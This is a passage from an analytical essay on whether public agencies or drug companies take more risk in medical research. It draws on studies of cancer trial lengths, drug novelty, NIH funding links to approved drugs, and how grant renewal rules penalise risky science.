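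Khan and colleagues make a similar complaint elsewhere in the same paper, arguing that industry sponsors concentrate on short-term goals and leave long-term effects on patients out of their studies. A funder can take risks and still be impatient for results, so it matters which risky projects it will wait for.

### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

The best evidence on how long companies will wait for results comes from cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, note that a company usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. It can do this quickly when most patients die within a year or two, but not when most survive for ten. Their example is two prostate cancer trials that reported results in 2011. Cougar Biotechnology, a company, paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the National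 Cancer Institute paid for an eighteen-year trial in patients with localised cancer.

To see whether this was typical, the economists gathered the trials listed in a national registry from 1973 to 2011. They sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and used each group's five-year survival rate as a measure of how long a trial would take. Patients with metastatic cancer, about 10 percent of whom survived five years, were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients with localised cancer, about 70 percent of whom survived five years, were eligible for about 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

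This pattern could have another cause, such as a lack of good ideas for treating early cancers. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators often accept blood and bone marrow measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Trials were no rarer for blood cancers with better survival. Blood cancers with poor survival also had about as many trials as other cancers with equally poor survival, which suggests that blood cancers were not simply easier to study.

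But any funder would rather have an answer sooner, so the economists also compared public and private funders. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded trials by about 13 percent. The private decline was about 50 percent steeper, though the paper puts the gap at 35 percent because it divides the difference by the private figure. The registry names the funder for only about half of the trials, which weakens the comparison. The contrast is much starker among the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years. Public money paid for all of them except a few that probably had the wrong start date.

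The economists also looked at the six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer. In every case, either public money had paid for the trials or regulators had accepted a result that could be measured sooner than cancer itself. For cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, regulators accepted evidence that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

### Patents that run out during the trial

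Patents help explain companies' impatience. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before human trials begin, because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. Each extra year of trials therefore leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition.

Budish and colleagues compare the period of protected sales with the drug's whole useful life. If companies are no more impatient than society, the protected share is

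1 − δ^(T − L)

where T is the length of the patent, L is the number of years needed to bring the drug to market, and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's, allowing for the chance that a better drug will appear. If δ is 0.95, a drug that takes three years to reach the market has protection for 58 percent of its useful life, measured by value. For a drug that takes eighteen years, the share is 10 percent. Both drugs could be equally good for patients, and equally likely to work, yet the company has far less reason to develop the slow one.

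The gap widens if managers are more impatient than society, as critics of corporate short-termism believe. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect comes from patents and how much from impatience. Starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would help if patents are the main cause, but would not be enough if impatience is. The formula leaves out a 1984 US law that restores some of the lost patent time for certain drugs.

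The economists also estimated how much life patients lost because of the delays. They calculated that if survival had improved for other cancers as it did for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, patients would have gained about one extra year of life each, or 890,000 years among Americans diagnosed in 2003. They valued this at $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This estimate doesn't isolate the harm done by companies' choices, because it includes the benefit of getting results sooner, which patients would gain whoever paid for the trials.

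### Do short trials serve patients?

Companies have a good reply to this criticism. People with advanced cancer have the most urgent need and the fewest alternatives, so testing drugs on them is work that many patients want. Quick trials also bring useful drugs to later patients sooner. Budish and colleagues accept part of this reply. In their model, society also prefers quick projects, and in their data, public funders also paid for fewer trials where survival was long. Their criticism rests on companies favoring quick trials more strongly than public funders do.

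That difference is hard to interpret. Public agencies may deliberately fund the slow trials that companies avoid, in which case public trials are not a neutral baseline. But agencies also test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed, which would make public trials look more like private ones and understate the difference.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* offers a more direct challenge. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that survival is high for three of the four. But these cancers are also among the most common, so market size could explain the trials. When Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, the link between long survival and fewer trials became slightly stronger.

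Heidi Williams, one of the economists, told The ASCO Post that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face. Companies avoid long waits, but the finding doesn't show that they avoid uncertainty. They back many drugs for late-stage cancer, any of which may well fail.

### Novel drugs

Krieger and colleagues tested companies' willingness to take scientific risks more directly, by measuring how closely each new drug candidate resembled earlier ones. Their score is the number of chemical fragments two molecules share, divided by the number found in either. They compared each candidate with every drug that had already entered human trials and kept the highest score. Mevacor, the first approved statin (a type of cholesterol drug), scored 0.25, so it was quite new. Zocor, a later statin, scored 0.82 because it closely resembled Mevacor.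 More than 15 percent of new candidates scored above 0.8.

More novel candidates were riskier in this data, though Azoulay and Greenblatt warn that novel projects are not always risky. A one-standard-deviation rise in novelty was associated with an approval rate 4.4 percentage points lower, a drop of about 24 percent from the average of 18 percent. Investors' reactions to patent awards implied that the same rise in novelty was also associated with patents worth about 10 percent more, even though investors could allow for the higher chance of failure.

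Novel drugs were better investments on average, as in the ten-project example, yet companies still developed many close copies. Krieger and colleagues suspected that companies feared running short of cash. If several projects fail at once, a company may have to raise money on poor terms, so it keeps some safer projects even though its shareholders could spread the risk by owning shares in other companies.

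Krieger and colleagues used a change in US law to test this. In 2003 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which raised the expected income of companies selling drugs to the elderly. Companies gained most if their drugs for older people had many years of patent protection left. The study compared companies that sold a similar share of their drugs to the elderly and had similar protection overall, but differed in whether the long-lasting protection covered the drugs they sold to the elderly.

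The companies that gained more developed more drugs, and nearly all of the increase was in novel ones. The estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in research spending led to 10 to 16 percent more novel candidates but at most 3 percent more close copies. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, so the companies were not just responding to demand from the elderly. Companies with little cash responded strongly, while those with large reserves hardly did. Public money thus encouraged private risk-taking through Medicare's spending on medicines rather than through research grants.

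The score compares drugs' structures, but drugs with different structures can do the same job, as the statins Crestor and Lipitor do. It also cannot handle biological drugs, which make up about a fifth of drug development. Krieger and colleagues found similar results when they measured novelty by the drug's biological target instead. They also found that about 56 percent of large companies' candidates were novel, compared with 47 percent for small companies, contrary to the popular image of the daring start-up. That supports the portfolio argument, because a large company can survive more failures, but it also means that many companies take less risk than the argument predicts.

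### Companies and basic science

Large companies have also withdrawn from some of the most uncertain research. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that scientists at American companies in a range of industries published fewer papers over time between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value companies' scientific research less, while the value they placed on patents held steady. The economists doubt that science had become less useful, and link the change to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business, which leaves a company with fewer places to use an unexpected discovery.

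This seems to conflict with the national statistics, which show businesses paying for a growing share of US basic research. But Arora and his colleagues counted papers from large companies up to 2006, while the statistics count spending by businesses of all sizes, including spending on research they never publish. Some of the growth came after 2006, and large AI laboratories are a clear exception to any general retreat.

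Companies can reply that they still pay for science but now get it from others. A drug company may license a discovery from a university or buy the start-up that developed it, which may be more efficient than running a large laboratory. But if the company waits until a discovery looks promising, someone else has to fund the research when its outcome is most uncertain.

### The risks that companies take

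The evidence shows that companies take a great deal of scientific risk once they have a drug to test. They pay for most Phase II and Phase III trials, knowing from experience that most drugs entering Phase II will fail. They have a weaker record of backing ideas that are both uncertain and slow to develop, and they are reluctant to pursue drugs that are very different from existing ones.

Companies take almost all the commercial risk. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 and found that only 49 percent appeared on a list of the 3,000 leading products in their first ten years on the market. Some of the others treat rare diseases and were never likely to sell widely, but many companies got little back for their money.

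Companies also accept competitive risk, often in exchange for less scientific risk. A company that copies a successful type of drug can be fairly confident that the approach works, but it has to win customers from the companies that got there first. A company that tries something new takes more scientific risk, and its rivals can learn from the result. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates produce more of these knowledge spillovers than incremental ones, which gives each company a reason to let another go first.

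## The view that the public takes the early risk and companies take the gains

Around 1960, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued that companies will spend too little on basic research because they cannot keep enough of its value, which tempts them to let others go first. This is still the standard argument for public funding of science. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has since gone further, arguing that the state takes the biggest risks in innovation and companies collect the rewards.

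### What a company can keep

Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) starts from the fact that basic research often proves useful in unexpected places. One of his examples, which Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) quote in *Back to Basics*, is Wallace Carothers's work at the chemical company Du Pont. Carothers studied very long molecules with no product in mind, and the work led to nylon. Du Pont sold so many kinds of chemicals that almost any discovery in the field was likely to help it somewhere. If a company with two or three products had made the same discovery, it would probably have been useful mainly to others.

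Such a company has few ways to make those people pay. Patents protect inventions, and Nelson assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature. The company could keep the finding secret, but then other researchers could not build on it.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Patents only partly solve this. If a company discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, then to capture the full value of the discovery it would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, anyone prompted to test similar metals, and everyone who gains from those tests. Basic research is the hardest to charge for, because its results are mostly used in other research.

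Arrow saw a problem even when a company owns its findings. Knowledge can spread without running out. Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a candle that lights another without losing its own light, in a passage quoted in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Any price for knowledge therefore shuts out somebody who could have used it without depriving anyone else. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, should finance research.

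Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 2 percent chance of a discovery worth $1 billion to society. A company that pays for it can keep 30 percent of that value.

| Million dollars | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Value if it succeeds | 1,000 | 300 |
| Expected value (2 percent of that) | 20 | 6 |
| Expected gain or loss | +10 | −4 |

The project's value to society is twice its cost, but the company should turn it down, even if its managers are patient and willing to take risks, because it would lose money on average. A large portfolio made the long shots in the industry example safer, but it wouldn't help here. Fifty such projects would cost the company $500 million and return $300 million on average.

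The company would go ahead if it could keep more than half of the value, or if a public grant covered a little over $4 million of the cost. The example therefore supports public funding, but not necessarily public laboratories. If the company could keep 60 percent, it would expect to receive $12 million and would do the project without a grant, so a grant would only replace its own money.

Akcigit and his colleagues tried to measure how much value companies miss, using French data for 2000 to 2006. They found that companies active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work, as Nelson's reasoning predicts. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that companies leave 68 percent of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries out of their decisions. This measure is narrower than the 70 percent in the example, which covers every benefit the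 company fails to capture.

Their model also implies that companies do too much applied research, so a tax credit for all research makes the imbalance worse. They calculate that the best subsidy would cover 49 percent of the cost of basic research and 11 percent for applied research. These figures depend heavily on the model, but they illustrate that the argument doesn't justify subsidising everything companies call research.

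### Weak points in the argument

The economist Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal rather than with the actual alternative, an imperfect government. Arrow had partly anticipated this by citing his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who thought government was too centralised and biased against risky inventions.

Hitch's comment on the paper described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and those that lost the competition lost that money. By the time he wrote, the Air Force was choosing from drawings and paying the winner's costs, so companies risked almost nothing and had a strong incentive to promise too much. But Hitch had no easy alternative to offer, because a new aircraft could by then cost up to $2 billion to develop, which no company could afford to lose.

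Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his earlier paper but corrected some of it, including what it said about patents, because American law now allowed them on isolated genes and purified proteins. These patents let a company keep more of a discovery's value, but they also let it shut out other researchers.

He also came to think that economists should not treat the uncertainty of research as if its odds were known. People often fail to imagine the path research will take, let alone give it a probability, so nobody would know the 2 percent in the example. That makes it harder for any funder to pick the right projects, and supports Arrow's advice to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in.

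Science does not always come before technology, either. Nelson recalls that William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to basic research, paid for by the telephone company that owned the laboratories, which produced new physics and won him a Nobel Prize.

### Mazzucato's stronger claim

Nelson and Arrow treat public funding as a way to correct something markets do badly. Mazzucato thinks this understates the state's role. In *Wealth Creation and the Entrepreneurial State* she objects that economists do not see the state as a "lead risk-taker" or an "investor of first resort". Her best-known example, from her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*, is the iPhone. It uses the internet, GPS, a touch screen and the Siri voice assistant, which all came out of government-funded work. Private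 investors arrived after the state had made the high-risk investments.

In her complaint about rewards, she compares the state with venture capitalists, who expect many of their investments to fail and use the profits from the winners to pay for the next round. She writes in an article for Evonomics that the state has no such "revolving fund". It takes the blame for failures such as Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and Solyndra, a bankrupt solar-panel maker, but gets no matching share of the gains from its successes. The result, in her words, is that "we have socialized only the risks, while privatizing the rewards".

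In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state* (2022), written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research body, she argues for arranging investments so that the public shares the rewards from the start, instead of relying on redistribution afterwards. She also wants policy to reward long-term investment and penalise rent-seeking (making money without creating value).

Public funding of the internet and GPS cannot explain why Apple succeeded with the iPhone and other phone makers did not, because they could use the same technologies. Apple also took a real commercial risk, as its rivals' losses show. Mazzucato can accept this and still hold that Apple's profits depended on earlier public spending. But that makes the state one contributor among several, and it doesn't settle how much of the profit the public should get.

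A revolving fund also fits badly with Nelson and Arrow's argument. Suppose the state pays for the $10 million project above and, if it succeeds, takes all $300 million that a company could have earned from it. The state still expects only $6 million back. Such a fund would shrink with each round unless it avoided the projects that companies turn down. Tax revenue from everyone else who benefits would recover some of the difference. The venture capital comparison works better for public loans to companies like Solyndra than for basic science, because a successful borrower has profits to share.

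### Public research behind new drugs

The best evidence on whether companies build on public research comes from medicine, where patents and published papers link grants to drugs. In *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023) studied 356 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2019. They searched for papers that named each drug or the biological target it acts on, then looked up the NIH grants behind those papers. NIH-funded research was connected with 354 of the drugs, all except a laxative and a drug that binds metals in the body.

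The grants totaled $187 billion, with 83 percent going to research on targets and 17 percent to research on the drugs. To compare this with company spending, Cleary and colleagues calculated an average NIH cost per drug, adding an allowance for failed trials and dividing the cost of studying each target among the approved drugs that act on it, 2.85 on average.

| NIH spending per drug (million dollars) | If one drug carries the whole cost of its target | If 2.85 drugs share it |
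|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | 1,345 | 472 |
| Research on the drug | 52 | 52 |
| Failed trials of other drugs | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 1,472 | 599 |

Their headline figure of $1.44 billion is a direct average for drugs that were the first to act on their target. They conclude that the NIH invests about as much in new drugs as companies do, and that the public should therefore receive a comparable return.

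That conclusion depends on counting everything the NIH spent on a target as a cost of the first drug. If all the drugs for a target share the cost, and the NIH's spending is counted with 3 percent annual interest, the NIH spent $711 million per drug. That is still a large contribution, but it is less than half of one of the study's industry estimates, $1.6 billion per drug including failures and the cost of capital. More drugs for the same targets will probably reach the market, which would lower the NIH's cost per drug further.

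The finding that 354 of 356 drugs had NIH-funded research behind them is also less striking than it looks, because the search for targets returned 1.9 million papers and the NIH had helped pay for about a fifth of them. With so many papers per target, the NIH was likely to have funded at least one. Some searches also picked up papers that had little to do with the drug, so the averages leave out the most expensive results.

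### From grants to patents

A citation in a company's patent is better evidence that the company's scientists knew of the public research. In 2017, Sampat, Danielle Li and Pierre Azoulay found that only 8 percent of NIH grants led directly to a patent, but 31 percent produced a paper that a company's patent later cited. Public research mostly reaches industry through published findings, which companies can use without paying.

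The same economists, with Matt Clancy, wrote the 2025 study of how a 40 percent smaller NIH would have affected new drugs. They applied the hypothetical cut to grants from 1980 to 2007 and used "at risk" for the grants with the weakest scores, which would have gone unfunded. The 557 approved drugs they traced were all small molecules, a group that excludes vaccines and most other biological drugs.

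| Link between the NIH and the drug | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent cites an NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At-risk grants produced at least a quarter of the cited papers | 65 | 12% |
| A patent acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |

The counts come from the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* reported that 59 percent of the drugs would have lost citations, but 59 percent is the share that cite any NIH-funded paper.

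The 51 percent is the least informative number in the table because patents on a drug may cite many papers. If each NIH-funded paper has a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a drug whose patents cite four such papers has an 87 percent chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant. In the study, 286 of the 331 drugs with any NIH citation, or 86 percent, had one from an at-risk grant. The 51 percent therefore mostly reflects how much NIH research companies cite. The 12 percent is a better guide to how many drugs relied heavily on research from at-risk grants, though the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

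The study also gives some reason to doubt that grants with weak scores funded unimportant science. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy reports no evidence that work linked to the at-risk grants was of lower quality. Drugs whose patents cite such work include Gleevec, which treats leukaemia.

### Would the drugs have existed anyway?

A company may cite a paper because it was essential or useful background, or because a patent lawyer wanted to be thorough. Azoulay and his colleagues accept this, and Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally".

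The leukaemia drug Gleevec shows why it is hard to say simply who takes the risk and who gains. According to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia in 1960. Over the next decades, researchers traced it to the fusion of two genes, and Owen Witte's group, partly with public funding, showed that the fused gene drove the disease. In the 1990s the oncologist Brian Druker worked with Novartis scientists to find a drug that blocked the gene's protein. Regulators approved Gleevec in 2001, and five-year survival rose from about 30 percent to 89 percent.

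Druker says his work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. Novartis would probably have had no target without knowing about the fused gene. But someone else might have found the gene a few years later, and citation counts cannot measure how long that delay would have been.

A 2019 study by Azoulay, Sampat and two other economists came closer to showing cause and effect by comparing areas of research that received different amounts of money partly by luck. NIH reviewers score proposals, but separate institutes pay for them out of separate budgets, so a proposal can win money at one institute with a score that would have failed at another. From these differences, the economists estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. About half of the extra patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's main area,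 as Nelson would have expected.

This shows that the link between public research and company invention is more than a habit of citing famous papers. The evidence is about patents, not medicines, so it doesn't establish how many drugs would have been lost.

Citations also miss research that influenced a drug indirectly, through other research, and scientists who trained on NIH grants and then went to work for companies. More than 90 percent of the patents on approved drugs acknowledge no government funding, yet laboratory managers have said in surveys that public science informs over 40 percent of industrial research projects. Citations and patent records can therefore overstate the role of any one grant and understate the role of public science as a whole.

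### A target is not a drug

Companies can also reply that turning knowledge of a disease's cause into a treatment takes much more work. They sponsored more than 99 percent of the launches that Cleary and colleagues studied. The NIH spent $8.1 billion on human trials of drugs approved in the 2010s, about a tenth of what companies reported spending, according to Harvard Catalyst's *NIH Spent $8.1B for Phased Clinical Trials of Drugs Approved 2010-19*. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* found that public money had helped produce only 119 of the 3,644 patents on that decade's drugs.

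Margaret Blume-Kohout compared NIH spending on 67 groups of diseases with the number of drugs in human trials. Sampat reports that she found strong effects on Phase I trials but no robust effects on Phase III. Public research thus seems to give companies more drugs to test without clearly increasing the number that reach the final stage. Companies also still face scientific risk, since nearly three-quarters of drug programmes fail in Phase II, which tests the theory of the disease in patients.

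*The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* challenges this view more strongly. It found that drugs with more private funding were much more likely to win approval, while NIH funding made no significant difference. In its model, the chance of approval was 97 percent with the most private and least public money in the sample, and 2 percent with the reverse. But companies spend more on a drug after it does well in early trials, so much of the private money probably followed success instead of causing it.

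The better reply to the companies' point is that their trials and the public's research carry different risks. Most studies of a protein or gene never lead to a treatment, and even if one did, nobody could sell its findings. That was the reason for public funding. Because the risks differ, adding up each side's dollars, as Cleary and colleagues do, cannot show who took more risk.

### Whose loss is it?

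When an NIH grant fails, no one at the agency goes bankrupt and taxpayers lose a few cents each, whereas the founders of a failed biotechnology company can lose years of work and their savings. Arrow saw this as an advantage of the state, writing that the government has "superior risk bearing ability", but it weakens the view of the state as a daring entrepreneur.

Large companies spread their losses too. Someone who owns shares in a hundred companies barely notices when one company's drug fails, and the managers who chose the drug may keep their jobs. If risk means the chance that a project fails, it makes no difference who pays. But the people who lose the most from a failure are often founders and scientists whose grants run out, rather than agencies or shareholders.

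The objection is stronger against the demand for equal rewards. Investors want a higher return for risks they cannot easily spread, but taxpayers hardly need one because the risk is spread among so many of them. Cleary and colleagues reflect this difference in the rates they use to account for the time money is tied up in research. The government's 3 percent rate adds $112 million to the $599 million the NIH spends per drug, while the companies' 10.5 percent rate would add $580 million. Mazzucato's supporters can answer that taxpayers still bear the losses and had no choice about investing, so they have a claim to some return, even if it is less than an investor's.

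Hitch warned that an agency that can bear losses may still be unwilling to risk them. If it funds only safe projects, it makes no use of the advantage Arrow described.

### What both sides can accept

People who think industry takes the bigger risks can accept nearly all of Nelson and Arrow's argument, because they are talking about projects whose rewards a company can keep. Those who stress the public's role can also accept that companies pay for most of the costly trials and that most of the trials they pay for fail. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the drug industry, calls the two kinds of spending complementary, and Cleary and colleagues describe the public contribution in similar terms.

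The evidence mostly supports that description. Sampat cites a study by Andrew Toole of seven classes of medicine between 1981 and 1997, which found that company research tended to rise after NIH funding did. Toole acknowledged that promising science could have attracted both, but the windfall study points the same way. ITIF cites models in which a lasting 10 percent cut to the NIH would mean 4.5 percent fewer new drugs, or about two fewer a year. If the effect grew in proportion, a 40 percent cut would mean 18 percent fewer. This rough estimate is much closer to the 12 percent of drugs that relied heavily on at-risk grants than to the 51 percent that cited at least one.

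Both sides also have reason to worry about cuts to public research funding that seem harmless at first. Azoulay expects a cut to start affecting new drugs about fifteen years later, with the effects growing from there, so companies could keep launching medicines based on older public research long after the money for new research had gone.

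## The view that the rules attached to the money matter more than its source

The NIH should find it easy to back projects that will probably fail, because a government can spread its losses over millions of taxpayers. Yet scientists often complain that it avoids such projects. People who think the rules matter most blame the terms of the funding: how few applicants win it, how the judges decide, how soon a scientist must show results, and what happens if there are none. If they are right, either a public agency or a company can back bolder science than the other by giving scientists more time and tolerating more failure.

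### Why an agency that can afford failure avoids it

When money is scarce, reviewers look for faults. In 2015 the NIH funded 16.1 percent of applications for new R01-type grants and 34.5 percent of applications to renew one, according to figures that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite. The NIH has made fewer awards in each of the past two years. With so few new proposals funded, one serious doubt can lead reviewers to reject a proposal, and bold proposals raise more doubts.

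How panels combine reviewers' opinions adds to the problem. Suppose five reviewers each give two proposals a score out of ten, and the agency can fund only one.

| Proposal | Marks | Average | Average without the lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Bold | 10, 10, 10, 4, 4 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

If the agency averages all five reviewers' marks, the safe proposal wins, even though three of them gave the bold one the top mark. If it drops the lowest mark, the bold proposal wins. Discussion can also hurt bold proposals, because reviewers may lower their marks after hearing criticism more than they raise them after hearing praise. On some panels, only one or two members study each proposal closely and present it to the rest, so a proposal is less likely to reach someone who loves it.

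Scientists are under pressure to get their grants renewed, because many academic researchers pay their own salaries out of grants and universities look at grant income when they decide whom to promote. If they must show results within four years, a project that needs eight years to work is a bad choice.

Applicants adjust their proposals to these pressures before a panel sees them. In interviews for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, researchers described cutting the riskiest parts of a project from the proposal to improve their chances. In a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, a private scheme, 78 percent said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. An agency's panels may be more willing to fund risky work than its portfolio suggests, because some of the riskiest ideas never reach them.

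Private funders can face the same pressures. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a study of how a global drug company chose among its own research projects, which found that its evaluators also put weight on feasibility.

### Manso's model of exploration

The economist Gustavo Manso worked out what better rules would look like. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, describes a worker who lives for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The worker can use a conventional method, which succeeds with a known probability p₁, or try a new one, whose probability of success p₂ nobody knows. The new method looks worse at the start but would look better after one success:

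E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

Here E[p₂] is the best estimate of p₂ before anyone tries the method, and E[p₂ | success] is the estimate after it has worked once. Someone who tries the new method learns something and can return to the old one if it fails. Trying it first gives more successes on average when

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂ | success] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂ | success] − p₁)

The amount subtracted from p₁ is what the worker should be willing to give up in the first period to get the information.

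For example, suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one either always works or never does, with a 36 percent chance that it always works. The formula gives a threshold of 33 percent, so the new method is worth trying, but only if the funding continues after a failed first attempt.

| Expected successes over two periods | Old method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues after a failure | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.04 |
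| A failure ends the funding | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The 0.32 is the 64 percent chance that the new method fails, multiplied by the 50 percent chance that the old method then works in the second period. The chance to try again made the experiment worth trying. A funder that stops paying after a failure removes that chance, so a sensible scientist goes back to the old method.

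Manso then adds an employer, who has to design pay that makes the worker choose the new method over the old one or not working. Ordinary performance pay pushes people towards the old method because it succeeds more often at first. The best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who starts badly and finishes well earns more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to make a long-term commitment to the arrangement, offer job security, and give prompt feedback so that the worker knows when to drop a bad idea.

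The threat of dismissal can discourage people from exploring, but it also stops them from doing nothing. Manso finds that it can either help or hinder exploration, depending on which effect is stronger. For work that repeats known methods, such as running a standard clinical trial, ordinary performance pay works better.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand. They found that people whose pay rewarded later success without penalizing early failure explored more and were more likely to find a better strategy. Manso also cites evidence that firms are more innovative when their venture capital investors tolerate failure, and in places where the law makes it harder to dismiss staff. All of these firms run on private money, so whether the funds are public or private cannot explain the differences between them.

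### What happens to risky NIH grants

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether the NIH penalises risk by checking which of its grants won renewal. They examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants held by 37,222 scientists between 1980 and 2015. About 45 percent of the cycles led to renewal. Because the NIH does not release rejected proposals, they used four measures to judge each project's risk from the papers it produced.

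The table compares the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants with that of the grants in between, in percentage points. The figures are adjusted for the scientist's age and record, the university, the year and the review panel, among other things.

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its best and worst papers differ widely in citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
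| Disruption | later researchers cite one of its papers but not the work that paper built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its topics are new to the scientist | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | other NIH grant holders in the field do not work on its combinations of topics | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

Measured by disruption, the riskiest grants were about 24 percent less likely to win renewal than the safest. On all four measures, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost, so NIH renewal seems to favour very safe work at least as much as it disadvantages very bold work. The most disruptive grants did slightly better than the next most disruptive.

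The penalty changed little over the 35 years and appeared across the NIH's institutes. It also applied to scientists who had said in their original proposals that they would move into a new subject. Although a panel had approved the move, they won renewal less often after making it.

Renewal rates rose with novelty by about as much as they fell with risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared together in the medical literature within the previous three years. A panel may gladly fund a new technique but reject a project that might not work. Some new ideas are also easy to test. Most specialists disbelieved Barry Marshall and Robin Warren when they proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but Marshall could show that it caused gastritis by swallowing it.

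### Is the penalty too large?

The researchers warn that some penalty may be justified. At renewal, a bold project that failed can look identical to a bad project because neither produced much, and a public agency has good reason to ask more of a scientist whose last four years produced few useful results.

They looked for signs that the penalty was excessive. A funder learns most from trying something when it knows little about the field or the scientist, so the penalty should be smaller in those cases. Instead, on most measures, scientists with their first R01 and those early in their careers faced a larger penalty than others. On two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, the penalty was also larger in more novel research. Members of the National Academy of Sciences faced a smaller penalty, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

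Among renewed grants, the riskier ones later produced papers that company patents cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. That evidence is weaker, because risky projects produce a few very large successes, which could raise their average even if panels held every grant to the same standard. On the measure of extreme outcomes, the result reversed once the researchers adjusted for how productive the first cycle had been.

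The main finding is a correlation, and the data could overstate or understate the penalty for risky work. A scientist who moves to a new subject may not want to renew the old grant, and the study counts that as a loss. The measure of extreme outcomes also partly picks up weak papers, which a panel should mark down. But the sample leaves out grants that produced no papers and every proposal that the NIH rejected at the start, so the true penalty could be larger. Nobody has comparable records for company projects, so these results cannot show whether a company would have kept funding more of the risky ones.

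### New ideas and NIH money

In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) started from published papers and checked which had NIH support. They listed the medical terms in each paper's title and abstract, looked up when each term first appeared in the literature, and used the newest term to date the ideas behind the work. Their main comparison covers 992,633 papers published between 2010 and 2016 by US-based scientists.

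The NIH supported more than 60 percent of the work that used ideas 10 to 25 years old, and about 50 percent of the work that used either the newest ideas or only long-established ones. The newest ideas were not at this disadvantage in the 1990s, so Packalen and Bhattacharya conclude that the agency became more conservative, despite several programmes meant to make it bolder.

The NIH's support for fairly new ideas also depends heavily on the fields it funds, such as genetics, where most ideas are young. When the economists compared work in the same field on the same type of idea, most of the advantage disappeared, and support for the newest ideas fell clearly below average. In clinical research, the NIH was much less likely to support papers that mentioned a new drug than those that mentioned only older ones. That may reflect a sensible division of labour, since companies pay to test their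 own new drugs.

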